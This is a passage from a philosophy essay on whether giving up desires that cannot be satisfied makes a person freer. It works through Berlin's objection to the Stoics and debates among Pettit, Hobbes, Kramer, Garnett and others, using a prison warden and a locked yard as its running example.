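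The objection about the tyrant is also easier to answer. A defender of the inner citadel can add the condition that the person must have given up the want herself, which excludes people whose wants a tyrant has removed. But a Stoic who gives up her own blocked wants meets this condition and would still count as freer, so Berlin needs both objections.

The tyrant is a poor example to use against Epictetus. The tyrant's subjects want the life he has designed for them, but he could take it away tomorrow, so by Epictetus's test they are slaves, like the tame lions Epictetus describes. To free them in the Stoic sense, the tyrant would have to teach them to care about nothing he controls, and then he would have no way to threaten them. The example refutes the simple definition of freedom that Berlin attributed to Mill, but if Berlin thought it also refuted the Stoics, he was mistaken.

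Berlin's corrected definition raises a difficulty here. If freedom is a matter of open doors, a persuader who has left every door as it was has not made his subjects any less free, so it is unclear why the result is the *antithesis* of freedom. One answer is that real tyrants close doors as well, and condition people not to notice or object. Another is in Berlin's account of Kant, a few paragraphs earlier, where he describes "all thought control and conditioning" as a denial of what makes people human. On that view the persuader wrongs his subjects by treating them as material to shape, whether or not he closes any doors. This explains the wrong well, but it appeals to the ideal of being one's own master, which Berlin had classed as positive freedom. The open-doors definition stops the tyrant from claiming to have liberated anyone, but doesn't by itself explain what he did wrong.

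A ruler may also restrict his subjects without trying to change what they want. Philosophers often say that a constraint reduces freedom only if somebody imposed it intentionally, and Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued that Berlin's point about preferences supports this view. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, rejects their argument and proposes that a constraint counts if somebody can be held morally responsible for it. Intentional restrictions show ill will, and he argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too. Berlin's lecture could support either view, because he says in one place that coercion implies *deliberate* interference and in another that people can be responsible for oppression "with or without the intention". Suppose a warden closes the prison workshop to save money and never wonders whether anybody used it. After a year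 the prisoners have stopped missing it, without any conditioning or Stoic practice. Hindriks would still count the closure as a loss of freedom if the warden can be blamed for it, even though the prisoners no longer want the workshop.

### Does understanding necessity make a person free?

People can also lose a desire by learning that nothing could ever have satisfied it. Berlin takes up this idea in the fourth section of the lecture, where he describes a tradition running from Spinoza to Hegel and Marx. In his first example, a schoolboy sees theorems he doesn't understand as something an authority forces on him. Once he grasps the axioms and the rules, he sees that the theorems couldn't be otherwise, and he no longer wishes they were. Likewise, a musician who has absorbed a score doesn't feel that it restricts her playing.

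The rationalists generalize from such cases. Someone who understands that a thing is necessary can't rationally want it to be different, so it can't frustrate her. If everything that stands in her way is necessary, full understanding would make her completely free. Berlin notes that, on this view, knowledge liberates people by sparing them the frustration of attempting the impossible, not by offering "more open possibilities amongst which we can make our choice". This is the retreat to the citadel again, except that the person loses the desire through insight rather than training in indifference.

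This version is more attractive because the person has learned something true. If the prisoner discovers that one of her locked doors is only painted on the wall, she is right to stop wanting to go through it, since there was never anything behind it. She has lost an illusion and saved herself some disappointment, but she has no more ways out than before.

Berlin returned to the question in "From Hope and Fear Set Free" (1964), an essay on whether knowledge always makes people freer. He agreed that it often does, because it lets them do things they couldn't do before. A man who learns that his fear of open spaces has a treatable cause may become able to go out, and a prisoner who learns that the guards never lock the workshop can use it. But Berlin argued that knowledge can also take abilities away. A singer who becomes too aware of how she sings may lose the spontaneity her singing depends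 on. So we can't conclude from the concepts of knowledge and freedom alone that more knowledge means more freedom overall. He also argued that knowledge makes a person freer only if she can then choose to act differently because of it. If everything she does follows as necessarily as a theorem, understanding this gives her no alternatives.

Berlin's objection assumes his own definition of freedom as having alternatives, and Spinoza meant something else by the word. But the rationalist view has a practical weakness under either definition, because people are often wrong about what is necessary. Berlin gives Marx's examples of the laws of supply and demand and the division of society into rich and poor. Marx thought that people had made these arrangements and then mistaken them for laws of nature. If he was right about the division into rich and poor, a poor man who accepted his poverty as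 inevitable was mistaken. Learning the truth would revive his blocked desire and make him angrier. If freedom is measured by the absence of frustration, that would make him less free, even though learning the truth is the first step towards doing something about his poverty.

### Have the Stoics only adapted?

A Stoic can object that Berlin has confused him with the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox would presumably change his mind if someone lowered the branch. Epictetus thinks that wealth and office aren't worth depending on, and he says so to the senator, who has nearly every option in Rome open to him, as well as to the slave. Since he holds this view even about people who can have these things, it isn't an adaptation to being denied them.

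This is a good answer to the charge of sour grapes as people usually understand it, but it works less well against Berlin's own formula, "what I cannot be sure of, I cannot truly want". The senator has his office but can't be sure of keeping it, which is why Epictetus tells him to stop wanting it. In the argument about freedom, the reason for dropping a desire is always that somebody else controls its object. Similarly, a woman who has friends might decide that friendship isn't worth having because friends die. Unlike the fox, she has the thing she dismisses, but she still judges how good it is by how secure it is.

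The Stoics had a separate argument for classing wealth and health as indifferents. A Stoic who gives up his desire for wealth for that reason is not guilty of any form of sour grapes, and he may even be right about wealth. Berlin can admit all this and keep his main point, which never depended on the Stoic's reasons. A prisoner who stops wanting to leave is still locked in, whether he stopped out of self-deception or wisdom. Berlin did not need the damaging phrase "sour grapes" to make this point.

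### Another kind of freedom

A second reply is that by "freedom" the Stoics meant independence, while Berlin means open options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast between how many doors are open and "going through the right doors for the right reasons". If these are separate ideas, Berlin and the Stoics can both be right, because the prisoner can be freer in one sense and no freer in the other.

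Berlin largely accepted this. In the 1969 introduction he discusses the Stoic Posidonius, who supposedly told his pain during an agonizing illness that it could never make him hate it. Berlin says that such detachment is freedom "in one sense", but not the freedom people lose when someone imprisons or enslaves them. In the lecture he makes a similar concession about Sophocles, who said that old age had released him from sexual love as from a cruel master. Berlin comments that this experience was as real as liberation from a human tyrant.

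Berlin thought that the political sense of liberty was the basic one and that the inner sense was something like a metaphor. In the early draft, he says that a man in the grip of an infatuation may be a "slave" to his passions, but that no one thinks he is a slave in the way that Uncle Tom was a slave to Simon Legree, his owner in Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel. Spisiak reads Berlin as treating liberty as a family of related meanings, all of which involve the absence of obstacles to choice, and as warning against theories on which people are metaphorically free while literally unfree. The history of the word supports Berlin, since moral philosophers took the language of slavery and tyranny from politics. But a word's origin doesn't determine what it can mean now, and after two thousand years of use the inner sense is hardly a misuse.

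So Berlin's objection becomes narrower. He can't claim to have shown that inner freedom isn't freedom, and by 1969 he no longer seems to want to. He can still object when somebody offers it as a substitute for outer freedom. Epictetus does this when he says that a freed slave has merely exchanged one slavery for another, and that the man who freed him gave him nothing that matters. A slave-owner could say the same to a slave who asked for his freedom. In the introduction, Berlin warns that treating the two senses of freedom as one leads to confusion in theory and can be used to justify oppression in practice. That danger is real, although Epictetus, who had been a slave, was hardly trying to excuse slave-owners.

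### Locks and threats

The third reply starts from the tyrant's failure to frighten the sage. People who have nothing to lose are hard to govern, and some of the Stoics whom Epictetus admired defied emperors. According to this reply, the citadel is where resisters get their courage, so it is unfair to call it a place to hide. Berlin knew that the doctrine could encourage defiance, and he says that the ideal of the self-governing individual entered the liberal tradition "at least as deeply" as the idea of negative liberty did.

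Inner freedom surely leads some people to resist and others to withdraw. Someone who doesn't mind prison has less to fear from breaking an unjust law, but also less reason to want the prison gates open. The ascetics in Berlin's lecture live at the edge of society and leave it as it is, while Helvidius stayed in the senate and died for it. The difference seems to depend on whether a person keeps her sense of duty when she gives up her fears. But even when inner freedom gives people the courage to resist, Berlin could welcome it as a means of removing obstacles without calling it liberty.

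Threats pose a harder problem for Berlin than locked doors do. Suppose the warden leaves the library open but takes away the supper of any prisoner who uses it. Most prisoners stay out, but one who has stopped caring about supper goes in and reads. Her indifference would not have got her through a locked door, but here it has changed what she can bring herself to do. Berlin thought that the difficulty of carrying out an option affects how much freedom a person has, and this option has become much easier for her.

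Berlin can still reply that before the warden made his rule, a prisoner could read in the library *and* eat her supper. Now nobody can do both, including the woman who isn't hungry. She has escaped the warden's influence over her, which matters a good deal, but she hasn't regained the option he took away. If enough prisoners ignored the threat, he might drop it as useless, and then they could all read and eat, including those who had been afraid.

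## Does the objection show that freedom is more than getting what one wants?

Berlin states his objection in a few sentences. The philosopher Philip Pettit turned it into a six-step argument in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Pettit was criticizing the definition of freedom as doing what one wants, which he calls freedom as nonfrustration and attributes to Hobbes.

Imagine that the warden has locked the prison yard and left the library open. The argument then runs roughly like this:

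1. Assume that a person is free in a choice between two options if nobody stops her from taking the one she prefers.
2. A prisoner who prefers the yard is then unfree in the choice between the yard and the library.
3. If she preferred the library, she would be free in that choice.
4. So she can make herself free by coming to prefer the library, although the warden and the doors stay as they were.
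5. But nobody can make herself free just by accommodating herself to an obstacle.
6. So the assumption in step 1 is false.

Steps 2 and 3 only apply the definition in step 1. Step 4 adds that people can sometimes change their preferences, which is hard to deny if we allow that the change may take years. Step 6 follows once we accept step 5, so the argument depends mainly on step 5. Most people would probably accept that step without much thought, but Hobbes would not have.

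### The shut tennis court

Hobbes spent years arguing about free will with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, and one of their examples was a man deciding whether to play tennis. Pettit (2009) summarizes the exchange in a lecture handout, *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*. Bramhall asks whether the man is unfree in his decision if somebody has shut the door of the court without his knowing. Hobbes answers that it is "no impediment to him that the door is shut" until he has a will to play, so the door does not hinder him if he decides to stay at home.

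Hobbes thought that an obstacle impedes an action only while someone is trying to perform it, and that nobody tries until he has finished deliberating. While the man is deciding whether to play, he is not making any attempt that the door could stop, and afterwards he makes one only if he has decided to play. So Hobbes could accept the first four steps of Pettit's argument and reject the fifth. On his view, a man who stops wanting to play really has removed the impediment.

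So Berlin mostly assumes what he needs to prove against Hobbes. Anyone who accepts step 1 and knows what follows from it will reject step 5. But many people who say that freedom is doing what you want have never asked what follows from that, and Berlin himself hadn't in 1958. They can learn from the argument that two of their beliefs conflict, but not which one to give up.

Hobbes's words give some reason to keep step 5. He told Bramhall that a free agent is someone who "can do if he will and forbear if he will". The man outside the shut court can forbear if he wants to, but he can't play if he wants to, so by this definition he is not a free agent where tennis is concerned, whatever he prefers. Hobbes also says that a man in bonds lacks the liberty to walk, without adding that the man must want to walk. It is a strained reading to apply these remarks only to people who are trying to do the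 thing in question, though Hobbes may have meant them that way.

His answer about the tennis court may sound right because the man stays at home willingly. John Locke, writing later in the century, separated willingness from freedom. In his example, some people carry a sleeping man into a room and lock him in with somebody he has been longing to talk to. He wakes up and is glad to stay. Locke concluded that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Pettit allows that the man who skips tennis may even be responsible for not playing. He credits this idea to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that people can be responsible for what they did even if they couldn't have done otherwise. Berlin can accept all of this and still say that the man had no choice about tennis.

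Pettit finds a second argument in Berlin, which is about what is worth having and doesn't rely on step 5. Berlin wanted everyone to have an area of life in which they are their own master and needn't account to anyone for what they do. If only the door a person pushes on has to be open, she has such an area only as long as her preferences suit whoever controls the doors. This is a good reason to care whether the other doors are open, at least for people who share Berlin's ideal.

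A defender of nonfrustration could also try a smaller repair than Berlin's, and say that a person is free if nobody prevents her from doing what she wants *and* the obstacle didn't make her want it. A prisoner who has talked herself into preferring the library would then be unfree, while a bookish one who never cared about the yard would be free. This blocks step 4, but it has the drawback that the two prisoners differ in freedom even though they face the same locked gate and have the same wish to read. On Berlin's definition, neither is free to go to the yard.

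How much the argument proves depends on what "free" means in step 5. Pettit is talking about freedom in a particular choice, which *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes as a set of options that the person can realize or not, depending on her wishes. With the yard locked, the prisoner has no choice between the yard and the library, and wanting the library can't give her one. On this reading, step 5 is very hard to deny.

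But Epictetus wouldn't need to deny it. He claimed that a prisoner who stopped caring about the yard could be a free *person* even though she still couldn't walk into it. To refute him, step 5 would have to be the claim that nobody becomes a free person by accommodating an obstacle, which is what he disputes. The argument succeeds against nonfrustration as an account of when someone is free to choose between two things, but it doesn't refute the Stoic account of a free person.

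### Expected interference

Hobbes's approach survives in a more technical form. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, in "Freedom from Fear" (2007), proposed that a state that cares about freedom should minimize *expected* interference. For a choice between two options, A and B, Pettit writes the Hobbesian quantity as

P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, and P(Int if A) is the probability that somebody would interfere if she did.

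Suppose the warden now leaves the yard unlocked but stands at the gate and turns the prisoner back nine times out of ten. He never interferes with anyone in the library. If she chooses the yard with probability 0.8 and the library otherwise, her expected interference is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.72. After some months she tires of this and chooses the yard only one time in ten. Her expected interference is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.09. It has fallen by seven-eighths, although the warden is just as ready to turn her back as before.

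| What happens | Chance she chooses the yard | Chance he turns her back if she does | Expected interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| She loses interest in the yard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The warden relents instead | 0.8 | 0.1125 | 0.09 |
| She loses interest, and he then turns her back every time | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

By this measure, her losing interest has the same effect as the warden letting her through on about eight of every nine attempts. Once she has lost interest, closing the yard to her completely adds only 0.01 to the total.

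Pettit's criticism is the same as Berlin's objection. Each term in the sum multiplies the probability that the warden interferes with an option by the probability that the prisoner chooses it, so she can lower the sum by adapting her preferences. As Pettit reads Berlin, she is free only if P(Int if A) and P(Int if B) are *each* low, however likely she is to choose either option. The 0.9 in the table therefore counts against her freedom before and after she loses interest.

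Goodin and Jackson had a sensible worry, though, about theories on which any possible interference, however improbable, makes people unfree. *Being Free, Feeling Free* describes the thinking behind views like theirs. Rogue police officers, muggers and dictators with nuclear bombs could interfere with us at any time, but under the rule of law a violent attack on any given person is so unlikely that we should discount it when we work out how free she is. Weighting options by how likely people are to choose them also makes sense for some purposes. For example, a government that can afford to clear only one of two blocked roads should usually clear the one more people want to use.

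The mistake is to use the weights people have after the blockage has discouraged them. One could instead use the probabilities that they would choose each option if nobody interfered. The prisoner's weight on the yard would then stay at 0.8 and her score at 0.72 however resigned she became, so resignation would no longer count as a gain in freedom. It may be difficult to estimate what she would have wanted in an open prison. Berlin still wouldn't accept the repaired measure, because locking a door she would never have wanted to use wouldn't lower her score.

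### The doorkeeper

Pettit thinks that Berlin should have gone further. A person's doors may all be open only because a doorkeeper who could shut them happens to like her. Pettit's second argument has the same form as the first, but is directed at Berlin's own view, freedom as noninterference:

1. Assume that a person is free in a choice if nobody would interfere, whichever option she took.
2. A prisoner whom the warden would turn back from the yard is then unfree in the choice between the yard and the library.
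3. If he came to like her and let her go where she pleased, she would be free in it.
4. So she can make herself free by ingratiating herself with him, although he keeps all his power.
5. But nobody can make herself free by ingratiating herself with someone who could block her.
6. So the assumption in step 1 is false.

Pettit concludes that a person is free only if the options are open and nobody has the power to close them at will. This is freedom as nondomination, also called republican freedom because its defenders trace it to the Roman republic, where free citizens, unlike slaves, did not depend on a master's will. Pettit quotes Richard Price, an eighteenth-century Welsh philosopher, who denied that people are free if they depend on another's "indulgence" or "accidental mildness".

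We can make the arithmetic match the earlier case exactly. Suppose the warden turns the prisoner back with probability 0.9 on days when he is hostile to her, and never when he is friendly. If he is hostile eight days in ten, her chance of being turned back when she tries the yard is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. She flatters him until he is hostile only one day in ten, and the chance drops to 0.09. Pettit therefore requires that the chance of interference with each option stay low *even if the doorkeeper turns hostile*. When the warden is hostile, her chance of being turned back is still 0.9.

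Someone can refuse to average over the prisoner's preferences and still average over the warden's moods, because his moods affect whether she can get into the yard and her preferences don't. Getting in becomes no easier when she stops wanting to go, but it does become easier when he takes a liking to her. Berlin can reasonably call this change in the warden's mood a gain in her freedom, though an insecure one.

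Danaher (2013), in *Freedom*, a blog series on Pettit's article, accepts the adaptation argument but finds the alleged absurdity about ingratiation less intuitively compelling. He turns to an example Pettit takes from Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century English writer. Law and custom gave husbands authority over their wives, so a wife could act only with her husband's permission. If he was kind and she was charming, he might never refuse her anything. She would then have freedom as noninterference, but Pettit thinks it obvious that she would not be free.

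But people also charm their friends, for instance to get invited on a hike, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree. Danaher answers that the wife needs her husband's favour for whatever she does, because social institutions have put her under his will, whereas the friend has no such hold over anyone. That seems right, but it relies on the idea of domination, and the argument was supposed to show that we need that idea. Someone who doesn't already think that living under another person's power is a lack of freedom could describe the wife as free but insecure. Pettit's step 5 therefore begs the question against Berlin much as Berlin's own premise does against Hobbes, and fewer people find step 5 obvious than find Berlin's premise obvious.

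The word "free" is again used in two senses, one for choices and one for persons. A slave who charms his master into letting him go to the market is free to go there, but he is still a slave. Berlin's definition correctly counts him as free to go. Pettit cares more about whether the man is a slave, and says that the republican tradition always concentrated on the free person rather than the free choice. On Pettit's account, a free person has adequate protection, equal to that of other citizens, against anyone's power to interfere in the basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. A slave with a generous master has no such protection, however many choices his master allows him.

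### The bully and the apple

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a "pure negative" view, on which a person is unfree to do something only if other people prevent her from doing it. They reject step 4 because they don't think ingratiation makes anyone freer, even on their own view. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, retells Kramer's example of Barry, a bully who won't let Ernest eat an apple. After Ernest flatters him for a while, Barry lets him eat it. Ernest was free all along to eat the apple later if he flattered Barry first, so he used an option he already had and gained no new freedom. He never had the option of eating the apple without grovelling.

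Kramer (2010) accounts for the loss in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* by arguing that a person's overall freedom depends on which combinations of options she can exercise, together or in sequence. If a powerful man would punish her for disobeying him, she can't both disobey him and do what the punishment would prevent. The prisoner who can read in the library or eat her supper, but not both, has lost such a combination. Someone who lives under a bully loses many, so Kramer thinks that a proper account of negative freedom already covers what republicans care about.

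Carter makes a similar point about probability in a passage quoted in Jonah Goldwater's *Freedom and Actual Interference*. He says that dominated people are less free because they are more likely to suffer constraints than they would be if nobody dominated them. Goldwater goes further and argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. Pettit's latest definition gives this argument some support because it counts a credible threat as interference, and an employer known to fire people for their politics can be threatening while saying almost nothing.

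This reply works well for most bullies, who do make people adjust their behaviour, but less well if the flattery succeeds for good. Suppose Barry becomes so fond of Ernest that he never troubles him again. Ernest can then eat his apples *and* keep his dignity, so he has more combinations available than before. Kramer can say that this future was open to Ernest from the beginning, but he also has to say that Ernest is now freer than he was and became so by grovelling, which leaves a little of the consequence that Pettit finds absurd.

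Kramer would probably accept it. He describes a man strong enough to mistreat everybody around him, but so shy and reclusive that he never will. His neighbours don't have to adapt to his wishes, and Kramer thinks his strength barely reduces their freedom. Republicans have to say that he has severely curtailed it, which Kramer considers a distortion. Pettit does hold that a person can have subjects without wanting any. The case helps Kramer partly because the man is a recluse. If a husband had the same power over his wife and were just as unlikely to use it, many people would be less willing to say that she had lost nothing.

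Pettit also has some trouble keeping people's attitudes out of his theory. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012), by Michael Harbour, argues that Pettit's response to Kramer and Carter leaves him with a dilemma. One option is to concede that domination doesn't limit a person's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. But then the wife Wollstonecraft describes could free herself by coming to believe that her husband's authority was good for her, and the adaptation problem would return.

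Pettit does let a person's will matter in one way, as an example in Moen shows. A man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice. That evening he asks for the key and the friend refuses. On the pure negative view, the man is unfree to open the cupboard. On Pettit's view, the friend has interfered with him but hasn't made him unfree, because the friend is following the man's own instructions. The man must be able to control what his friend does, not merely approve of it. So a prisoner who has come to like the lock on the yard is still unfree, unless he asked for the lock and could have it removed.

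### Can anyone do without doorkeepers?

Several critics argue that republican freedom is impossible. Kramer makes the argument against the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds, whose conception of freedom he classes as republican. He points out that government officials could act together to remove any of a person's options, if necessary by killing her. Even if they have no inclination to do so, her options still depend on their wills. So if a person is free to do something only when her opportunity to do it doesn't depend on anyone else's will, nobody living under any government has ever been free to do anything.

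Moen traces several replies in this debate. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner say that they meant only to ensure that nobody can interfere with impunity, not to make interference impossible. Keith Dowding objects that people often get away with breaking the law. Pettit then sets a lower standard, the "eyeball test", which people pass if they have enough protection to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. But that protection depends on the wills of officials. Frank Lovett and Pettit answer that no group could coordinate well enough to take over the legal system as long as social norms keep citizens vigilant. In "Freedom and Trust", Thomas Simpson, another critic who thinks republican freedom is impossible, objects that norms can change, so people still depend on one another's wills.

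The republicans' replies may rescue a workable ideal, but they weaken the ingratiation argument. If relying on other people's goodwill always made a person unfree, Wollstonecraft's husband would be unfree too, since enough of his neighbours acting together could overpower him. Pettit needs to say that some people are much more exposed than others, and his conditional probabilities let him do so. A hostile neighbour in a well-policed town might succeed in stopping someone one time in twenty, while a hostile husband with the law behind him might succeed nearly every time. But then Pettit's theory, like Carter's, measures freedom by how probable interference is. The main difference is that Pettit's ignores how likely the powerful person is to become hostile, which is a much smaller disagreement than the one between Berlin and Hobbes.

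It may also make little difference to policy. Moen argues that the institutions people need to pass the eyeball test, above all reliably enforced rights, are practically the same as those that would promote pure negative freedom. In his view, the two ideals require different institutions only if republicans demand stronger protection, which would further restrict what everyone can do. A wife who could leave her husband and take her property with her would be freer on either theory.

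### Unfree or inferior?

Niko Kolodny, an American political philosopher, thinks that republicans have identified a real wrong but misdescribed it. According to Pettit, Kolodny's 2023 book argues that people have a claim not to stand below others in a social hierarchy, and that this matters more than domination. This view suggests another reason why liberation by flattery sounds absurd. Someone who fawns on a powerful man is behaving as his inferior, so it seems wrong to congratulate her on her liberation, whatever has happened to her options.

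We can test this with a case that involves no flattery. Imagine an employee whose boss could fire her for her political opinions but never would, because she once pulled his daughter out of a river. She says what she likes and has never flattered him. Republicans would say that she still speaks by his permission. Anyone who is less sure that she is unfree than that the flatterer is unfree should suspect that Pettit's step 5 seemed plausible largely because of the flattery.

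In a paper for a colloquium at New York University in September 2026, Pettit replied to Kolodny that a person can be subordinate, in Kolodny's sense, without being open to anyone's interference, because she has less influence or gets less respect than other people. Subordination also depends on how the parties take their situation. Either the stronger has to use or welcome his power, or the weaker has to submit to it by showing fear, or gratitude that he doesn't use it. A dominated person, by contrast, may not know her position. She may learn only years later that somebody could have interfered with her at will, and realize that she had been less free than she thought.

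Pettit notes that, on Kolodny's view, the weaker party can presumably end her subordination, but not her domination, by refusing to submit. This is close to Epictetus's account of Diogenes, who told the man who bought him how to dress. On Kolodny's view, as Pettit presents it, Diogenes might not have been subordinate to his owner. We can say that his inner refusal changed their relationship without claiming that he was free to leave.

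Pettit resists any such move where freedom is concerned. He even prefers the word "independency" to "independence", because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency, which is roughly what the Stoics were after. He says a brave or defiant person doesn't pass the eyeball test merely because she feels no fear. She must have no good *reason* to fear anyone's power to interfere with her. The Stoic who tells the tyrant to go ahead and chain his leg claims to meet this condition, since he thinks a tyrant can't take away anything worth fearing to lose. To show that the Stoic fails the test, Pettit has to say that chains really are bad for the person who wears them.

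## Can losing a desire ever make a person freer?

The prisoner's case suits Berlin's argument well because nothing else about her situation changed when she stopped wanting to go through the three locked doors. In other cases, losing a desire makes a practical difference. A smoker who loses her craving can catch her train, and a captive who no longer minds dying is hard to order about. Berlin could accept that both have become freer. He denied that giving up a blocked desire *is* a gain in freedom, which is compatible with thinking that losing a desire sometimes *causes* one.

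To tell whether losing a desire made a person freer in itself or only by opening a new option, we can imagine her losing the desire without gaining the option, and then gaining the option while keeping the desire. If she becomes freer only when she gains the option, losing the desire was just a way of opening it. If she becomes freer without gaining any option, her case is a real exception to Berlin's objection.

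### Cravings and fears

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979) that desires and fears can be obstacles to freedom too. A woman with an irrational fear of public speaking may turn down a career she would have loved, though nobody stands in her way. A man may wreck a relationship he values because he can't stop making spiteful remarks. Taylor thought that such people can reasonably see the fear or the spite as an obstacle, since they could lose it without losing any part of who they are.

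Most defenders of negative freedom resist this, and *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett 2022) uses Taylor's terms to explain why. These defenders treat freedom as an "opportunity concept", so a person with a huge range of options who is too indecisive to take any of them is still very free. Positive freedom is an "exercise concept", so a person has it only if she actually acts in the right way, for example rationally or authentically.

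Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work on addiction shows how the inner citadel can reappear inside a theory of self-mastery. His unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that want. Frankfurt calls the second want a second-order desire, because its object is another desire. The addict could end the conflict by losing the craving or by ceasing to mind it. If a free will were a will without inner conflict, he could therefore free himself by giving up his second-order desire, which is the kind of retreat Berlin objects to. Frankfurt avoids this result by saying that even a *willing* addict doesn't have a free will, because the craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not. Frankfurt's test is what would happen if the addict wanted something else, much as Berlin's is what would happen if somebody tried the door.

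Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, puts more weight on the conflict between desires. A sprinter in the starting blocks can't help lunging forward when she hears the gun, but nobody calls her unfree for that. She would be unfree, he thinks, if she also wanted to stop and the urge to run overcame that wish. On this view an irresistible desire doesn't by itself make someone unfree, so the addict who has stopped minding might seem to be free. But Christman also holds that a desire is autonomous only if the person was in a position to reflect on how it developed and did not, or would not, resist it. Factors such as drugs or emotional stress must not have clouded that reflection. An addict who made peace with his habit while he was high fails this test. One who did so sober might pass, and then Christman and Frankfurt would seem to disagree about him.

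Christman's conditions also make inner obstacles very common. He says his desire to sleep isn't autonomous, because he would rather go on working without it and reflection won't make it go away. If so, he would become a little freer by drinking a cup of coffee that removed the desire.

Garnett denies that desires as such are constraints. Someone who prefers apples to oranges can still choose an orange. If wanting one thing prevented people from doing another, he argues, everyone would always be prevented from doing anything except what they actually do. Someone so virtuous that she is almost certain never to behave badly is still free to do so. Garnett allows one exception, a desire that makes the alternative physically impossible. Curing that kind of compulsion opens a new option. Ordinary addictions may or may not be like this, but since many people give up smoking, most cravings for cigarettes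 presumably don't make quitting physically impossible.

Suppose, though, that the smoker's craving did make the station unreachable. If the craving vanishes on a day when the trains aren't running, she still can't get to her appointment. If a nicotine patch lets her wait for a cigarette she still wants, she can catch the train without losing the desire. So where the train is concerned, losing the desire is only a cause of the gain in freedom, not the gain itself.

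If freedom is self-mastery, however, losing a desire can be part of becoming freer and not just a means to it. Even with no trains running, the smoker is rid of a craving she didn't want to be moved by, and on Taylor's or Frankfurt's view that is part of ruling oneself. But she gains no new option, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes, people who govern themselves are not guaranteed a greater range of options.

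This doesn't help the prisoner much either. The smoker becomes freer because she *disowned* her craving, which nobody had blocked. The prisoner probably has nothing against her wish to leave and may be proud of it. If she gives it up only because the gate is locked, she hasn't removed a desire that was controlling her against her will.

### When a threat stops working

The prisoner who didn't care about her supper could use the library despite the warden's rule. Berlin can say that she didn't regain any option, since she still couldn't use the library and have supper on the same day. Garnett's distinction between prevention and coercion suggests that she gained something else, and that defenders of negative freedom ought to count it.

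Garnett begins with a mugger who threatens to stab a man unless he hands over his wallet. The man is free to hand it over, because nothing prevents him, but he doesn't do so *freely*. Prevention concerns what a person can't do, while coercion concerns what she does, because nobody can coerce a person into an action she never performs. Hobbes concluded that fear is consistent with liberty, since the man could have kept his wallet and been stabbed. Garnett accepts that Kramer's point about combinations applies here, since the man can no longer both keep his wallet and stay unhurt, but he thinks it leaves something out.

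Garnett's main example is a chip that A implants in B's heart. A can kill B at any moment by remote control, and he uses this power to make her serve his every whim. After five years the chip breaks, but nobody notices, and they go on as before for another five years. Nothing now prevents B from defying A and surviving, so if freedom is only the absence of prevention, the malfunction has liberated her completely. Garnett finds that implausible, since she is still shining A's shoes in order to stay alive. He concludes that negative freedom has two parts, being unprevented and being uncoerced, and that B has regained only the first.

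An obvious reply is that B's ignorance still prevents her from defying A. Garnett answers that she could find out at any time just by disobeying. He compares her to a woman in Kramer's example whose kidnapper has forgotten to lock the shed. The woman believes the door is locked and never tries the handle, but she is free to leave.

Suppose instead that the chip works perfectly, but in the sixth year B stops caring whether she lives or dies. Her options are the same, since she still cannot defy A and survive. But A can no longer get his shoes shined by reaching for the remote control, and if B shines them anyway, she does it for some reason of her own. In Garnett's terms, B is as prevented as before but no longer coerced, because she has lost a desire.

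This looks like a real exception to Berlin's claim. A threat coerces somebody only if she acts on it because she cares about what she would lose, so the coercion ends when B stops caring, even if A doesn't relent. Berlin's image of doors fits this part of Epictetus's case worst. The gain may be short-lived, because A can still press the button.

It also differs from the renunciation that Berlin attacked. B gave up her attachment to something she had, her life, which A was using to control her, whereas the prisoner stopped wanting things she didn't have. The warden wasn't using the three locked doors to make her do anything, so she escapes no pressure by ceasing to care about them. If he started offering the yard to any prisoner who informs on the others, her blocked desire would give him a hold over her, and she could end it by losing interest in the yard. Philosophers disagree about whether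 an offer can coerce anybody, but he could at least no longer use this one to influence her, though she still couldn't go into the yard.

### Learning to like hiking

Some changes of desire open options because other people respond to them. In one of Pettit's examples, somebody learns to like hiking and so gains a companion. We can imagine that her friend hikes every Sunday and refuses to take anyone who will complain. Once she enjoys hiking, she can go along, which she couldn't do before.

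Here she gains a desire, but losing one can have the same effect. A man who can't bear to lose at chess may find that nobody will play with him. If he stops caring so much about winning, he may have opponents again.

In both cases the change of desire causes the gain in freedom but is not itself the gain. The hiker would have had the same new option if her friend had become more patient, or if she herself had kept hating hills but learned to hide it. The chess player would gain nothing by becoming a better loser if all his old opponents had moved away. Kramer might add, as he did about the bully and the apple, that the hiker could have gone walking with her friend all along by first learning to like hills, which would make even this gain smaller than it looks.

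A locked door normally stays locked whatever people want, but a prison could make release depend on what prisoners want. For example, a parole board might release only those who have stopped asking to leave. A prisoner who really lost the desire to leave would get out, and she would certainly be freer, because the board would have opened the gate. A prisoner who still wanted to leave but deceived the board would also get out.

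### Fred, Ami and the only copy of the book

Berlin's corrected definition leaves out the person's own desires. *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (Carter and Kramer 2008) describes a "pure negative" view that also leaves out every measure of what options are worth. Since nobody's preferences appear in the definition, the view seems to rule out becoming freer by changing what one wants.

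Dowding and van Hees (2007) argue in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* that a conception of freedom that leaves out preferences has counterintuitive results of its own. Their example involves two people, Fred and Ami, and a single copy of a book.

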